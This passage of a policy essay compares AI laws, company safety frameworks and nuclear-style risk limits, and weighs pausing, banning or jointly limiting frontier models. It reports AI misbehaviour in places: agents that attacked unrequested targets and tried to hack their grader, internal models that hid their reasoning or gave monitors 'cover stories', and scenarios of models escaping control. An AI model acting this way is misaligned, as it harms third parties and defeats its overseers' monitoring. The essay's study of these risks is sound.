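California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is weaker. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The law sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be, and a developer with inadequate safeguards has to stop only if its own framework requires it to.

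A developer that breaks its framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The developer can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that makes a precise promise to stop therefore takes on a legal risk that it could avoid by being vague or by making the promise outside the framework. Anthropic has a separate compliance document for SB 53, so it could break its best-known safety policy without necessarily breaking the law.

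In 2025 New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred large developers from releasing models that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban would have worked more like the British practicability duty than a fixed limit, because a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. From January 2027, the act will require large developers to publish frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

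Three proposals in the US Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. None had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could stop a model, but a developer would have no federal limit to meet beforehand, as with the ONR limits that are only policy. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which puts the burden on the developer. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

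### Anthropic's conditional promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

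The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), explains that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI develops, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Other responses were harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its word. A commenter on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, the policy could have said so.

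Anthropic's reason for the change would no longer apply if every developer kept to the old rule, so the change fails the test for when a regulator may raise a limit. The company can reply that it cannot bind its competitors, whereas a regulator can bind every plant at once. That is a fair defence, but it also means that a limit a company sets for itself will last only while the company thinks it can keep to it without its competitors doing the same.

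The new policy has four capability thresholds. One covers AI that can help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical and biological weapons, and another covers AI that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new types. The third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The last covers AI that can automate, or dramatically speed up, research in important fields, starting with AI itself. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses this last threshold, and its promises to delay depend on that label. The table summarises these promises, and its bottom row shows the case they don't cover.

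| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival soon will | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer has a significant lead |
| All rivals with highly capable models can make such an argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
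| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown | Nothing specific | No |

The promise in the third row resembles relevant good practice, except that Anthropic promises only to try. In the last row, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. It clarified in April 2026 that it is free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not oblige it to pause.

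### When has a model crossed the line?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met under either of two conditions. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, or two years of ordinary progress in one, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, and that the trend is likely to accelerate further. For example, if developers normally tripled both their computing power and how efficiently they used it each year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and doubling the rate would raise the yearly gain to about 81-fold.

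In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the unredacted report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

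On 10 November, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that the public cannot check this, because some of the forecasts are secret. Using forecasts is sensible, because a company that waited to measure a doubling might find out too late. But outsiders cannot dispute a secret forecast as they could a measurement. The speed limit in the SAFE AI Act would have the same problem unless government evaluators had access to the data.

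Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy calls for ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of Anthropic's models' behaviour and better efforts to find weaknesses in its own safeguards. Anthropic may also have to delay, depending on what it knows about its rivals, as the table's first two rows show.

Anthropic nevertheless paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay is six weeks, but chief executive Dario Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Outsiders cannot tell from the company's policy whether the delay was compulsory, and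 Anthropic will decide when its safeguards are good enough to end it.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, set something close to a fixed limit. The company would not release a model whose risk was above "medium" after safeguards, or continue developing one whose risk was still "critical".

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this with two capability thresholds. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "High" means that a model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" that it could open up new ones. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a High model needs safeguards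 before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI itself decides what is sufficient.

Fortune (2025) reported that, under the 2025 version, OpenAI would also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The company would relax its requirements only after confirming that the danger had really changed and checking that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also admit the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

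OpenAI did stop some work when a model approached the Critical threshold in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was developing, and that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence that its safeguards worked.

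OpenAI had to work out much of what "safeguards during development" meant as it went along. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, had pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical abilities. By August 2026, OpenAI required automated monitoring that used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This stopping rule is unusually clear, but it applies to individual runs, not to the decision to build the model. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and set out the safeguards for releasing it.

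Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in much the same way. In the first version, from May 2024, the company planned to pause development or release, or take extra precautions, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. Under the September 2025 version, general release has to wait until an internal governance body accepts a safety case for each level the model has reached. In the February 2025 version, the company had also warned that its use of these procedures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. That warning leaves more room than OpenAI's clause because it includes no conditions.

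### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, graded the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored each against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The table compares the median with the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practices in the group.

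| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them measurably. Most also avoided committing to stop, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Most scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks.

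The researchers graded companies' written commitments, not their conduct, and gave credit for having a commitment without judging its quality. Two of them, Siméon Campos and Henry Papadatos, had helped to design the ideal framework behind the criteria. A company could lose marks for choosing a different but reasonable approach. Still, the gap between 18% and 54% does not depend on whether that ideal is achievable, because each practice behind the higher figure had already been adopted by at least one company. The pauses of 2026 suggest that a company may do more than its framework requires. But someone reading a vague framework cannot know in advance whether the company will, and has no grounds to complain if it does less.

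The grades predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. The study had already found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that several measured their risk against their competitors'.

### How marginal risk moves the limit

In the standard process set out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an organisation decides at the planning stage how much risk is acceptable, before it analyses any particular risk. It then reduces each risk to that level. But if a company counts only marginal risk, the risk its model adds to a baseline, the total risk it can accept rises each time a competitor raises the baseline by releasing a more dangerous model.

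Suppose a company will accept a 1% chance a year that its model enables a major cyberattack, and its new model would carry a 2% chance. Under an absolute limit, the company must wait to release it. Now suppose a rival releases an equally dangerous model. Attackers need only one such model, so a second might raise the total chance from 2% to 2.2%. If the limit applies to marginal risk instead, the company can release its model, because the added risk is only 0.2 percentage points.

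If both companies are still deciding whether to release, and each assumes the other will, each can attribute the first 2% to its rival. Both then release, and neither takes responsibility for most of the danger. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as accounting for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but a rival's release is avoidable if the rival is waiting to see what Anthropic does.

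The argument also works only when one model can substitute for another. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the second raises the chance of at least one escape from 1% to 1.99%. The second company adds almost as much risk as it would if the rival's model didn't exist, so the rival's model doesn't excuse the added risk.

OpenAI's requirement to stay safer than the rival slows the decline in safeguards but does not prevent it. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attacks and a rival's stopped 90%, OpenAI could drop to 91% and still be safer than the rival, but it would let through nine times as many attacks as before. Only its promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had kept that promise.

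Anthropic's safeguards are mostly procedural. If it argues that its marginal risk is small when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish how it compares with competitors, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is intended to represent the public interest, must both approve. The company also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These requirements make its reasoning easier to criticise but set no upper limit on risk. An operator cannot use this argument under British nuclear law, because a worse reactor elsewhere would not make the operator's own risk tolerable.

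### Should companies set the limit?

Fingleton's case for letting ministers decide which nuclear risks are tolerable is even stronger for AI. Most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe have no say in a company's policy. A developer gains from a release and bears only a small part of the possible harm. It can also change its limit when the limit becomes inconvenient. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The last version revised the threshold for AI research, and four months later the company declared that threshold met. Most of the changes across the five versions were clarifications or improvements, and the company logs them all publicly.

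The industry has a practical case for setting its own limits. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will be enough. It found its earlier lists of required controls too rigid. Developers know their models best and can rewrite a policy within weeks, whereas legislation takes years. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can improve the whole industry by example. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices.

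Amodei's example may work for practices that cost little or help with recruitment. It has worked less well for the promise to stop, which OpenAI qualified in 2025 and Anthropic gave up in 2026. The argument from expertise is stronger, but it supports letting companies choose tests and safeguards, not how much danger the public should accept. Nuclear operators know their reactors better than ministers do, but they still have to meet dose limits set by others.

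Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for outside rules. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough. Amodei wants legislation to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and to limit the speed of AI development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to act quickly and promises proposals for controlling the pace of development. A summary of a later OpenAI post, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), describes a series of shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

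## What follows if advanced AI cannot be made tolerably safe

A developer could take every practicable measure and still find that its next model carries more risk than the public would accept. The largest companies may already be close to this point. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so it is hard to tell how common these doubts are, but neither company disputed them in its reply.

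Five days later, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote to the prime minister. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute knew of no method for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, and saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems. A model that sometimes disobeys may still be tolerably safe, but a developer that cannot make its models reliable may run out of practicable measures while the risk is still high.

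A regulator who finds an intolerable risk at a nuclear plant can recheck the estimate, change the activity, prohibit it, permit it temporarily, or let it continue for exceptional reasons. The table shows what each option could mean for an AI developer.

| Option | Training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck the estimate | Halt the run until the new estimate is ready | Only the tests that the estimate needs | None yet |
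| Build a narrower or weaker system | Cap the computing power, or train for one field | Fewer permissions, and no work on the next model | Products for particular tasks |
| Prohibit | No run likely to produce such a model | Switch the model off, then lock it away or delete it | None, and withdraw any version the company still controls |
| Permit for a time | No larger runs before a fixed date | Safety research under close monitoring | None, or a few users with a specific need |
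| Keep for exceptional reasons | Only if stopping would put people in greater danger | Defence against a dangerous system already in use elsewhere | Only what that defence requires |

### Rechecking the estimate

Estimates of AI risk are easy to dispute. Raman and colleagues note that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and often span a very broad range. A developer who estimates a risk of 1 in 1,000 can probably find a respectable argument for 1 in 100,000.

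A fair recheck would also look for dangers the first estimate left out. Collman, Rogero and Brewer critique five companies' safety frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They want developers to estimate how likely they are to overlook a dangerous ability, or to look for one and fail to detect it. Tests show only the least a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of it.

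Suppose the known routes to catastrophe have a combined risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, but there is a 1% chance that the developer has missed a route with a yearly risk of 10%. That possibility adds 1 in 1,000 a year, which makes the total risk 11 times the original estimate.

Rechecking may also get harder with each new model. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. Mills's sources describe advanced internal models that hide their reasoning or give monitors a misleading "cover story". A developer should therefore finish rechecking its current model before training a stronger one.

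### Building something narrower or weaker

If the estimate holds up, the developer could build a less dangerous system. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, favours tools for specific problems in fields such as health, energy and education (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Potteries could still make the same plates after they gave up raw lead glazes, but a narrow medical system might deliver only part of the benefit expected from a general one, and nobody knows how large a part.

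Mills also reports the idea of keeping the strongest models inside the companies and offering outsiders products for business, science or mathematics. This limits what customers can do, but the companies still have the dangerous models.

A regulator could also limit the computing power used in training. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that much. People could keep using existing models.

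Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because developers learn to do more with the same amount. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, after three years a training run at the computing limit would achieve what now takes 27 times as much computing. MIRI's proposal therefore restricts some AI research too. Inspectors would find research harder to police than chips, since a few people can do it without a large data center.

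### Prohibiting release, use or training

A ban has to cover the stage at which the harm could happen. Criminals can misuse a model only if they have access to it, so banning public release removes most of that danger unless somebody steals the model. It does much less to stop a model from escaping human control, because that could happen inside the company. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a sufficiently powerful model could escape even during training.

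Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 from misuse by outsiders and another 1 in 1,000 from loss of control. If the company keeps the model to itself, it might remove the first risk entirely, but the second would still be ten times a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000.

An incident in July 2026 showed that models can do harm before release. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to break into the system that was grading them. One of their victims was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

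If only release were banned, a developer could still use its model to build a more dangerous successor. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Collman and colleagues had already found in early 2025 that company policies missed this point. Anthropic's policy had standards for release and security but none for training, and Google DeepMind's classed the danger from AI that speeds up AI research as misuse. Companies have since partly corrected the omission. OpenAI, for example, has required monitoring during development.

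On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked a California court for a much wider ban. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In their complaint, they object that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they rely on the state's Unfair Competition Law and call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better ones. No court had ruled on the claims when the report appeared the next day.

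A British inspector can prohibit dangerous work even if the employer has broken no law. The California judge has to decide whether the companies are acting unlawfully, and no US statute sets a limit on AI risk, so the suit is an awkward way to decide whether the risk is tolerable. But an order would stop five competitors at once, which no company can do by pausing on its own.

### Permitting a dangerous model for a time

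ONR sometimes lets an existing plant run above a risk limit while the operator brings the risk down. An AI regulator could similarly let a developer study a model it has already trained, but bar it from larger training runs until a fixed date.

Amodei argues for slowing down to give researchers more time to study the dangers of AI models. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn little from them about those dangers. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and he believes an extra year or two of this work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk.

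Sellafield's missed dates show that a temporary permission needs enforceable interim targets. The operator must also be able to afford to stop. Collman and colleagues point out that Anthropic once promised to manage its finances so that it could pause training, then dropped the promise from its policy. A regulator could make a financial plan for pausing a condition of the permission. Without one, a company counting on revenue from its next model has a strong reason to ask for an extension when the deadline arrives.

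### Is advanced AI a new plant or an existing hazard?

Stopping a model before it is trained is like refusing permission for a new nuclear plant, because neither decision leaves behind something dangerous that someone must look after. The comparison is imperfect because the chips and the research remain, and somebody else may use them.

A trained model that its developer has not released is more like a finished plant that has yet to start up than like the waste silos at Sellafield. The waste stays dangerous even with everything switched off, whereas a model does nothing unless a computer runs it. The developer can delete the model or store it securely. Storing it keeps it available for research, but someone could steal the file. A temporary permission is harder to justify for such a model than for Sellafield, because there is usually a safer alternative.

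A company that offers a model to the public only through its own servers can still withdraw it after release. Customers may depend on the model by then, so withdrawing it would be disruptive, much like closing a working power station.

The closest equivalent to the Sellafield silos is an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it. In one way the problem is worse than Sellafield's, because workers can eventually empty the silos but nobody can recall the copies of a published model. A ban might stop law-abiding users, but the people most likely to misuse the model would probably keep it. A regulator could still reduce the damage, for example by helping companies repair the software flaws that the model can find.

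The AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A regulator that finds a closed model's hacking abilities intolerable may therefore have only about half a year before anyone can download a model with similar ones. To prevent that, it has to act before developers publish the weights, and in every country where they might do so.

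### The case for a bar

Collman and colleagues begin with the size of the possible failure. If an AI system killed everyone, there would be no chance to correct the mistake. A bridge collapse may kill people, but it cannot kill a billion of them, and engineers can learn from it. Mass-produced cars went without three-point seat belts for more than fifty years. Many people died as a result, but there was still time to add them.

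Collman and colleagues add that mature industries assume they have missed something important and allow for it, whereas the company frameworks mostly guarded against dangers the companies had already identified. None of the five frameworks specified how much residual risk the company would accept. Collman and colleagues want each developer to estimate the total risk from its work, including dangers it has not thought of, and then either stop or explain why continuing is worth the risk. They examined policies from March 2025 or earlier, so some details are out of date, but developers still seldom say how much risk they accept.

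MIRI goes further in its proposed agreement, treating even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. It points out that governments strictly control risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. MIRI concedes that a ban is not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology. But because nobody knows how to give a superintelligence human values, the agreement would halt progress towards one until researchers solve that problem, which could take decades.

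Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute released a statement on 22 October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

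Signatories disagree about whether the statement is a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, calls it a global ban. Stuart Russell, whom Hardin quotes, says it is only a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. In practice it would work as a ban for now, because scientists do not agree that anyone can build superintelligence safely.

The statement's two conditions closely match HSE's grounds for banning an activity, which are a lack of confidence in the controls and public rejection of the risk. It would keep superintelligence prohibited while either ground applied. Neither ground depends on a precise estimate of the risk, which is a great advantage when regulating AI. But the statement leaves open how many scientists make a consensus and how to measure public support.

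The institute's own poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% do not want a race to superintelligence, but this doesn't follow, because a person can want regulation and still want their country to develop it first.

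### The case for proceeding

Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the benefits are too great to give up. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people could die because of even a short delay.

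Uncertainty about the risk strengthens this case. If a government could ban a technology because some experts guessed at a 10% chance of disaster, it could ban almost anything that alarmed enough experts. Amodei also thinks the chance of catastrophe depends on how carefully developers train, test and control their models, so a ban based on today's estimate might block a system that better methods would have made safe.

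A careful company that stopped alone could increase the danger, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its promise to stop. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks companies want to slow down, but he also sees a risk that one acting alone would hand control of the technology to whoever does not.

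These are strong arguments for trying to make AI safe, but they are weaker once a developer has tried everything practicable and the risk is still intolerable. Amodei himself relies on the belief that developers can build AI safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimistic view more than he argues for it.

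Weak estimates count against whichever side has the burden of proof. When the harm would be irreversible, the developer should have that burden, because a mistaken refusal of permission can be corrected later, although people will have died because of the delay.

The lives that superintelligence might save are the best candidate for an exceptional reason to tolerate its risks. A regulator might tolerate a dangerous plant that was the only source of a life-saving medicine, because the medicine already works and the plant endangers far fewer people than it saves. The cures that superintelligence might bring are still a forecast, and the people it might kill include the patients. A regulator would also have to ask whether a narrower system could find some of the same cures.

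### Does rivalry count as an exceptional reason?

HSE allows emergency services to take an intolerable risk for a short time when other people would be in greater danger if they didn't. A developer can similarly argue that if it stopped, a careless rival would put people in greater danger.

Suppose a developer's system has a 2% chance of causing extinction, and a rival is certain to launch one with a 6% chance unless something stops it. If the developer does not launch, the risk is 6%. If both launch and the risks are independent, it rises to nearly 8%. Launching therefore reduces the risk only if it has at least about a one in three chance of preventing the rival's launch. If the rival were only 50% likely to launch, that chance would have to be at least about two in three. If the two systems were equally dangerous, launching could never reduce the risk.

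The developer would have to show that the rival was close, that its own system was much safer and that launching would hold the rival back. A general fear of losing the race would not be enough. Governments hold much of the intelligence about foreign rivals, and a developer has an obvious incentive to believe that it is the more careful one.

Nearly every developer can also make this argument. MIRI's proposal reports that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the AI race because he believed it would happen without him. If having a rival were enough for an exemption, each exempt company would give the others grounds for an exemption too, and the limit would apply to nobody.

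A superintelligence that escaped control would endanger people who never agreed to the risk, and nobody could end that risk, whereas an emergency crew knows the danger and can leave when the rescue is over. Building a superintelligence first would not help a country that could not control it. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the United States should make it a priority to stop authoritarian states from dominating the world with AI, but would keep open the option of abandoning the race, because an uncontrolled system is dangerous wherever it is built.

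As a narrow exception, a government might still be justified in briefly running an intolerably risky model to stop a dangerous system that is already attacking hospitals or power grids. Ministers or legislators should make that decision, and the permission should end when the attack does.

### From an exemption to a shared limit

Rivalry is a better argument for a limit that applies to everyone. In the example, the developer's launch would carry a 2% risk of extinction even if it were certain to stop the rival. Suppose both sides agreed not to launch, and the rival would launch its system, with its 6% risk, only if the agreement failed. The agreement would be safer than the developer's launch if it had more than a two in three chance of restraining the rival. It would also give researchers time to make both systems safer.

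The agreement would need to include China. MIRI estimates that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Under MIRI's plan, the two governments would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and inspects the places that use them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

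MIRI admits that such an agreement would sacrifice useful AI, give up the US lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and says the political will does not yet exist. These are serious problems, and a limit that only honest countries obeyed could be worse than none. But they are reasons to work on verification rather than to exempt every country that has a rival, which would leave the race as it is.

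Amodei also wants coordination, but to slow development rather than halt it. He proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Any shared limit must be based on something inspectors can measure. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that Pachocki had proposed a common stopping point based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki argues that companies can game ordinary benchmarks more easily. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that perplexity is a poor guide to a model's full range of abilities, that companies can game it too, and that they might respond by putting more effort into the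 later stages of training. Anthropic would compare several measures. Computing power has similar faults but is easier to check from outside, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips. An agreement could start with a limit on computing power and add tests of dangerous abilities.

The companies should not choose the stopping point. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei proposed slowing the race while his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably, so the proposal did not appeal only to the leader. But a limit that suits every large developer may still allow too much risk to the public.

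On 30 November, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails": people should be able to make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

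The first guardrail could become a fixed requirement, but the government has not said how reliably people must be able to control a model, or what happens to one that falls short. The AI Security Institute's letter implies that no developer could currently meet a standard of perfect obedience. The institute is preparing international standards for the G20 to discuss, but it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. Governments would therefore have to give some other body the power to stop a model that failed.
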